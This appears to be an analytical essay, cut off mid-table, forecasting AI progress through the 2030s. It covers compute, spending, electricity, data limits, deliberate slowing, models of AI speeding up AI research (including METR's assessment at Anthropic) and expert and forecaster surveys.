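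The table is probably somewhat optimistic, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so efficiency appears to have improved about 3.3-fold. But if the company ran its 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 algorithms could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, so the improvement at that scale is only 2.5-fold. Davidson expects this bias to be small in companies' own figures, since they probably compare models a few months apart. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is more exposed to the bias because it covers several years of rapidly growing compute.

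### Kaplan's figures

Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The information comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer. The total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*.

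*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the limits of scaling, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2022 and that the computing power of the largest training systems has since grown about 3.55-fold a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected leading models in 2026 to use about 3 × 10^27 operations, at least 30 times as many as most Claude models used.

Forecasts based on training compute become less reliable because developers can evidently reach the frontier with less of it. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Even if those counts prove right, they won't measure how many models have frontier capabilities, since models below that threshold can have them too. A forecast that assumes a capability requires a certain amount of compute will tend to predict it too late.

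Kaplan's statement also suggests that algorithms have improved faster than outsiders thought. If analysts overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of four, they underestimate its algorithmic efficiency by the same factor. Correcting that error over a three-year period would raise an estimated yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to about 9.5-fold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov considers whether his earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models was off by about this much.

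Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Nesov thinks they probably used more than 10^26 operations, and guesses that Anthropic's next pretraining run will use about 1.5 × 10^27. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so they may still need many chips even if their final training runs are small.

Pretraining can also stall while capabilities keep rising. Developers track its progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

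In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this record shows little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the gains in that period came from training after pretraining.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before, with a break in the data in February 2026. The acceleration could last, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Capability measures haven't sped up nearly as much as the loss, so the fall is poor evidence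 for a permanently faster trend.

### Money and chips

Spending has the clearest limit. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in this spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Across the industry, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. At that rate, $1 trillion in 2026 would become about $8 trillion in 2030 and $200 trillion in 2036, which is more than the world produces in a year today.

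OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share of it, about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

The industry couldn't keep up fourfold annual growth for long. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling the amount of new computing power takes roughly three times as much money. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would have to reach $29 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's world output.

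Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) concluded that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue to 2030. According to a newer analysis, fast growth is still likely for the next few years, but growth in the leading companies' compute could slow around 2029.

The world's stock of AI compute would keep growing even if spending on new chips levelled off, because companies keep the chips they already have. Suppose new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year through 2029, as it has since 2024, and spending then stays flat while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would still grow about 15-fold from the end of 2029 to the end of 2036, compared with about 600-fold if the earlier growth had continued. Fifteenfold growth over seven years is about 1.5-fold a year, which corresponds to 69% of the recent pace in the table above.

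Construction times could slow progress sooner. Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow as data centres took longer to build. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, and Meta's much larger Hyperion site should take four to five years. Longer projects force investors to commit money before they know how well the previous generation of models has done. Builders have mostly avoided a slowdown so far, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

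Developers have also increased training compute by making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI estimates that this accounts for a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 and that it will end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. Beyond that length, a developer usually does better to wait for newer chips and algorithms. If training compute is growing fourfold a year, growth would fall to about 2.9-fold once runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up the difference by using more chips at once.

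### Electricity

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is double their 2025 total but an average of only 114 gigawatts.

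AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the projected increase, or roughly 43 gigawatts of continuous power. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the company would use almost a quarter of the increase three years before the projection ends. After that, either its growth would have to slow sharply or the world would have to build power supplies faster than the agency expects.

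The projection assumes governments' stated policies, so it isn't a physical limit. But the agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

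Better chips can partly offset limits on electricity supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its electrical capacity tripled, so it got about a third more computing from each watt every year. If that improvement continued and electrical capacity grew by only 30% a year, computing power would still grow about 1.7-fold a year.

### Text and training tasks

As compute grows, efficient pretraining increases the size of the model and the amount of text by about the same factor, so 100 times as much compute calls for about ten times as much text. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that there will probably be far too little natural text for the compute available in 2028 to 2030, and that there may already be somewhat too little. The post adds that this may be too pessimistic, because estimates of how much models can learn from a given text come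 from public research that nearly always assumed unlimited data. Developers who spend several years looking for better ways to use scarce text may well find some.

Kaplan's figures also imply that the problem will come later. By the same rule, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about a sixth as much text as one of 4 × 10^27, the size that *Slowdown After 2028* expected 2026 hardware to allow.

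Nobody outside the AI companies knows how close they are to running out of useful tasks for reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit applying only to pretraining could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which suggests that they still have room to expand it. A shortage of tasks would probably make progress uneven before stopping it altogether. Models could keep improving at verifiable tasks while falling further behind on tasks that require judgement.

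### Slower after 2030?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. The strongest argument for a slowdown concerns compute, which cannot keep tripling or quadrupling much beyond 2030 in an economy of roughly today's size. Whether AI progress slows as much as compute growth depends on revenue and algorithms.

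If AI does enough valuable work, its revenue could pay for much larger data centres. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. This growth explains why investors keep paying. But even $45 billion is less than a twentieth of the industry's yearly capital spending, and Epoch AI thinks the revenue growth rate almost certainly can't continue. Radar Digital also reports stagnant revenue at OpenAI and a forecast that the company will burn $45 billion in cash. To keep compute growing fourfold, AI would have to speed up the growth of the whole economy before spending levels off.

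Fast progress is more likely to continue through better algorithms than through growth in training compute. *My picture of the present in AI* gives 60% to 80% as a guess for algorithms' share of overall progress, somewhat more than the 56% implied by the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. If 80% is right, holding training compute constant would slow progress by only a fifth.

However, researchers have found these algorithms while their compute was growing several-fold a year, and they need chips to test new ideas. Compute and algorithms have improved together for so long that past data cannot show how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. A moderate slowdown in the early 2030s therefore seems more likely than a plateau or an unchanged trend, unless AI greatly speeds up the search for better algorithms.

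### Deliberate slowing

Companies and governments could also choose to slow AI down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

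Anthropic's delay hardly changes a forecast, though it may substantially affect the company's position in the race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic can keep researching better algorithms during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

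Amodei also proposed a waiting period between finishing a significantly more capable model and using it for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by only 126 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a stronger measure, a 15% cap on the compute that companies devote to improving capabilities.

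| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks to TED-AI, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

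These estimates aren't independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published theirs on the project's blog. If progress depends more on large training runs than the model assumes, a pretraining delay would matter more.

Only the cap comes close to changing a forecast to 2036 by a large amount, though an international agreement could change it much more. Lifland argues that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably require China's participation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. It also argues that US regulation alone would slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they would have weaker American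 models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

Proposed agreements may be difficult to enforce. As backslashN notes, many rely on monitoring large computing clusters, but Kaplan's figures suggest that smaller clusters may be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

A forecaster can treat regulation as a separate scenario. Suppose a milestone has a 70% chance of arriving by 2032 without a regulatory agreement and a 20% chance with one. If the chance of an agreement is 10%, the overall forecast is 65%. If it is 40%, the forecast falls to 50%.

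### Confidence in each driver

The percentages below are rough judgements of the chance that each driver will still add as much to progress per year as it does now. The last row instead gives the chance that no law or agreement has delayed progress by more than a year. The figures for spending, chips and electricity should not be multiplied, because enough revenue to pay for one would help pay for the others.

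| Driver | Recent growth | Likeliest limit | When it may matter | 2030 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading companies' compute spending | 3- to 4-fold a year | Their share of world compute, then the size of the economy | 2029–2030 | 15% | 2% |
| New chip capacity | 2.5-fold a year | Investment, chip packaging and memory | 2028–2031 | 30% | 5% |
| Electricity for AI | About 3-fold a year at OpenAI | Grid connections and power equipment | Already in some regions, widely by 2030 | 15% | 2% |
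| Natural text | No reliable figure | Not enough new text for larger runs | 2028–2030 | 35% | 15% |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | No public figure | Too few tasks with automatic checks | Unknown | 60% | 35% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 6-fold a year (range 1 to 50) | Compute for experiments, harder discoveries | Early 2030s | 60% | 40% |
| Freedom from deliberate slowing | Delays of days or weeks so far | A binding cap or international agreement | Any time | 80% | 65% |

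## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

If compute grows more slowly in the 2030s, AI progress will depend mostly on how fast researchers improve algorithms. AI already does part of that research. A better model lets a company find improvements sooner, and those improvements go into the next model, which speeds up the research further. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the possible result an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now call the process recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

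Forecasts diverge more over how much AI will speed up AI research than over any other assumption. Two forecasters can agree on all the data up to December 2026 and still disagree by decades about what follows, because one expects the speed-up to fade as discoveries get harder and the other expects progress to keep accelerating in an intelligence explosion. Forecasters who take an explosion seriously are also unsure how large it would be. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden guess that one driven by software alone would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

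### How the loop speeds up or fades

Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the version for AI. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a company gets from each unit of compute, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = δ × R^λ × S^(−β)

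where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort raises the growth rate 1.62-fold. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24% unless effort increases.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, R grows with S, because a company whose software is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With compute held constant, the growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β. In the example, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 1.62 × 0.76, or 1.23, so the next doubling takes 19% less time.

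The table shows how much a small difference in the exponents matters if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | λ − β = 0.3 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2 months | 12 months | 31 months |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 56 months | 120 months | 200 months |

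The 12-month figure is a round number. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, efficiency doubles in less than five months, and the totals fall to about 22, 46 and 77 months. But the totals count only from the point when AI does all the research, which it does not do yet.

In the first column, infinitely many doublings would take only 64 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such a "singularity" is harder to reach than the equation suggests, because it requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero. A company has to train and test a new model before the model can help with research. If each trip doubled efficiency and took at least three months, the first ten doublings would take 58 months instead of 56, but the next ten would take 30 months instead of 7. Such a limit hardly delays the first thousandfold gain, but it rules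 out the most extreme growth afterwards.

The equation also leaves out improvements in the quality of AI researchers, which could make growth faster. It includes only increases in their number, but companies would presumably also use them to build more capable ones.

### What the data can settle

We can use past data to estimate the ratio λ/β. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. The ratio then equals the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, both counted in doublings. For example, suppose effort grows fourfold a year, which is 2 doublings. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings, the ratio is 1.3 and the loop accelerates. If efficiency grows threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings, the ratio is 0.8 and the loop fades.

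Both gains are well within the range that Ho and colleagues found, and nobody has a good measure of total research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from the empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but the data don't support a much stronger claim.

Research also needs chips for experiments, and better software does not increase the number of chips. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort by a factor of only √2. That halves the effective λ from 0.7 to 0.35, which is below the β of 0.4, so progress gradually slows instead of producing the explosion in the first column. But better researchers would get more from each experiment, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly AI improves at choosing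 experiments. Forecasters have had to judge that with very little data.

### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project built the most detailed public model of this process. The team says that data support only some of the model's 33 parameters and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". It runs the model many times with parameter values drawn from ranges, and bases its forecast on the spread of results.

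The model begins with coding. The December 2025 version extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons to the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. It adjusts the trend down for slower growth in compute and staff, and up for AI's help with research. It can also make each doubling of the horizon easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. By August 2026, the team had added other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, and gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

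The next stage runs from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher. Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments sooner, but people still choose which ones to run because the AI's research taste isn't yet good enough. How long this stage takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows the company.

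In the model's last stage, AI does all the research. If the AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no extra chips. Otherwise, progress slows until the company adds more compute. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI speeding up chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

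The team has revised its forecasts several times.

| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028 (model medians) | |
| December 2025 | The same milestone in 2032 (model median) | Less help from AI before coding is fully automatic |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, previously late 2029) and mid-2030 (Lifland, previously early 2032) | Faster growth in time horizons |
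| August 2026 | 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The December revision came more from changes in the model than from new evidence about AI. Changing how the model treated partly automated research moved the forecast dates by three to five years. Lifland then added about a year and a half to the model's median to account for unknown errors and possible data shortages.

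In April, the forecasts changed mainly because of new measurements. After METR changed its task suite and tested new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

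### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November revision is based mainly on METR's study of whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

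METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

Adding other developers' models brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with progress at the same speed before and after. A lasting acceleration becomes the better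 explanation when the unreleased models are included.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

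Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of this, including the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. The 80% in particular depends on METR's judgement of documents that nobody else outside Anthropic has seen. METR is a much more independent judge than Anthropic. It disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

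Anthropic's public statements seem to have understated how much AI speeds up its research. In August, the company wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

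### From a twofold speed-up to 2027

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (four-fifths of a 90% acceleration is 72%). That speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The team kept only the model runs that matched this estimate. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 40 in 1,000 would have matched. The kept runs reach a Superhuman AI Researcher early, usually because their AI already has good research taste. The dates move later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than in the typical kept run.

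Filtering the runs is appropriate if the model is sound and something unlikely has happened. But an unlikely result is also evidence that the model is wrong, and if it is, the remaining runs may be poor guides to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

Besides using the filtered model, the team extended a chart from Anthropic showing how much of the company's research is done by AI at different levels of independence, which gave late 2027. They also extrapolated from the extra speed-up that researchers get with each point on the capabilities index. This gave July or December 2027, depending on how much they assumed AI had helped a year earlier. These dates also depend on data from Anthropic. All of the team's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

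In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if none existed by the end of 2028. With growth this fast, small changes in the acceleration greatly change the predicted date.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because compute also contributes to progress (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In the figures from Ho and colleagues, capability has been rising by about 0.53 units a year, with compute contributing 0.23 and algorithms 0.30. For the total to double while compute's contribution stayed the same, algorithms would have to contribute 0.83, or 2.8 times as much as before.

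Better algorithms depend on experimental compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each, so labour must speed up by 2.8², or nearly eight times. Cotra gives a range of four to nine. Several months of faster progress would use up the easiest ideas, raising the figure to perhaps ten, as if each researcher fitted ten working days into every day.

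In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff similarly put their own speed-up at 12-fold in October. But respondents may have been thinking of the times when AI helped them most, and other evidence suggests much lower figures.

Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

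METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial is good evidence that newer models help more, but it covered a single task on which success was measured automatically.

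OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3x.

| Evidence | Speed-up of researchers | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls | 12 | Working without the latest model |
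| Cotra's calculation | 4 to 10 | Research before AI helped much |
| Kwa's calculation | More than 2 | Coding in 2021–2024 |
| METR's trial | 1.8 | Opus 4.6 |
| Tadepalli's reading of the OpenAI survey | 1.3 | GPT-5.2 |

The last two figures are lower partly because they exclude any speedup from older models. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they were with no AI, the OpenAI figure would rise to about 2, still far below eight.

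### Tadepalli's other explanations

Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later grew doubtful, partly because of what the large estimates imply. Ten people rarely produce ten times as much research as one, so a company would need far more than seven times the staff to match a sevenfold speed-up of its existing staff. If output grows with the square root of headcount, it would need 49 times as many people. By this reasoning, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, but Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

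More compute for experiments may also have contributed to the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as a cause but, as Tadepalli points out, did not rule out the compute that researchers use for experiments. A model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, predicts that doubling experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Cotra's formula gives almost the same answer. Under that formula, doubling experimental compute would also halve the labour speed-up needed to double progress, from nearly eightfold to nearly fourfold.

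This seems to me the most damaging of the objections.

It fits Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on compute, and Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive would be foolish not to give them more chips. The reply is that some of the extra compute should then be attributed to AI, since AI made the chips worth buying. But a feedback loop that depends on buying more chips each time cannot keep accelerating once spending levels off.

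Google DeepMind's recovery also suggests that better internal models are not the main source of progress. In November its best public model was competitive again with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, after being far behind six months earlier. If better internal models were the main source, the leaders should have widened their lead. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, which weakens the argument.

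A separate objection concerns what happens after AI has automated AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI as one more research milestone. The team calls its translation from research skill to general ability very rough. Critics expect this step to need data from other fields, which faster AI research cannot supply. For example, an AI cannot find out how a five-year drug trial ends by running more experiments on chips. METR's study covered only AI research, so it is not evidence either way about this step.

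Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow quickly, because a company would use its Superhuman AI Researcher to build better AI. Todd's evidence that models are only a couple of years behind on hard-to-verify tasks also supports a short gap. Even so, the November forecast requires very fast progress in 2027. If "likely" means a 75% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year, a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 requires TED-AI to follow by the end of 2027 in two-thirds of those cases.

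### Naam's doubts about the loop

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but questions whether the process can sustain itself. Naam estimates from current data that this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to keep going, let alone accelerate.

If a feedback loop that just sustains itself has a strength of 1, today's has a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. A 10% improvement in AI would then speed up research enough to add another 1% or 2%, which would lead to a much smaller gain, and so on, for a total of between 11% and 12.5%. Naam argues that the loop is weak because large gains in what AI can do turn into small gains in research, companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and ideas get harder to find. Better AI may be necessary just to stop progress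 from slowing.

Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, which came almost six weeks after the 27 September essay, weakens that claim. But a twofold speed-up is still far from a runaway one, and extra experimental compute may explain some of it.

Today's data may understate how much AI could speed up AI research, because people still do the most important parts of the work. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go five times as fast. At 95%, it would go 20 times as fast. The largest gains therefore come as automation nears completion, and earlier measurements could miss them. But the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the judgement tasks at which models do worst, and a shortage of chips for experiments would limit even a fully automated laboratory.

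A forecaster can reject a 2027 explosion without expecting slow progress over the decade. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an eight-parameter model that does not require fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. At February 2026 rates of progress, before the assessment of Anthropic, the model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. In most runs, research output rose 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

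The next year should help distinguish these views. If the loop is strong, Anthropic's progress should rise well above twice its old rate during 2027, even after allowing for any extra compute for experiments. A steady twofold rate would be harder to interpret, because sustaining it would require AI to speed up researchers more and more as new ideas became harder to find. A fall back towards the old rate would support Naam's view, unless a company or government had deliberately slowed the work.

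## Asking experts, forecasters and the public

Even the most detailed model of AI research depends on numbers that nobody has measured, so its makers use their own judgement to estimate them. Forecasters can also ask other people what they expect. In the past few years, researchers have surveyed three groups about AI: thousands of AI scientists, people with a good record of forecasting other things, and the public. Enough time has passed to check many of their answers.

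### Who answers the questions

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published in leading AI journals and conferences. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 of them, and 15% took part. It paid respondents, sent many reminders, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI's dangers would have little extra reason to reply. The next survey, in December 2024, had over 1,000 respondents, according to Todd, but its results came out well over a year later.

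Researchers who know how AI works may still be bad at assigning probabilities. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics, but few specialise in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. Many of the same people answer each time, so the institute can track how their views change. LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered AGI and time horizons. The ninth, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and other harms.

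AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 drew 421 volunteers, mainly through the website's newsletter and posts on X. In a review of the results, Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, which made them far more bullish than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. AI Digest has also collected forecasts for 2026, which nobody can fully score until the year is over.

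On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, anyone can enter a probability and receive a score once the answer is known. On prediction markets, people bet instead. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 the markets' central estimates for AGI were in the 2030s, at least seven years before the 2047 estimate for HLMI from surveyed AI researchers. The estimates differ partly because the platforms' questions set a narrower target than HLMI.

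### What LEAP's panel expects

LEAP's AGI question is about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

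The 2050 date doesn't account for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057. These figures are rough because the expert with the median probability isn't necessarily the one with the median date.

The panel also forecast the year in which METR's 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The last two columns of the table show the doubling times implied by the panel's median answers, assuming the horizon reaches eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

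| | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon reaches 8 hours | Doubling time during 2026 | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
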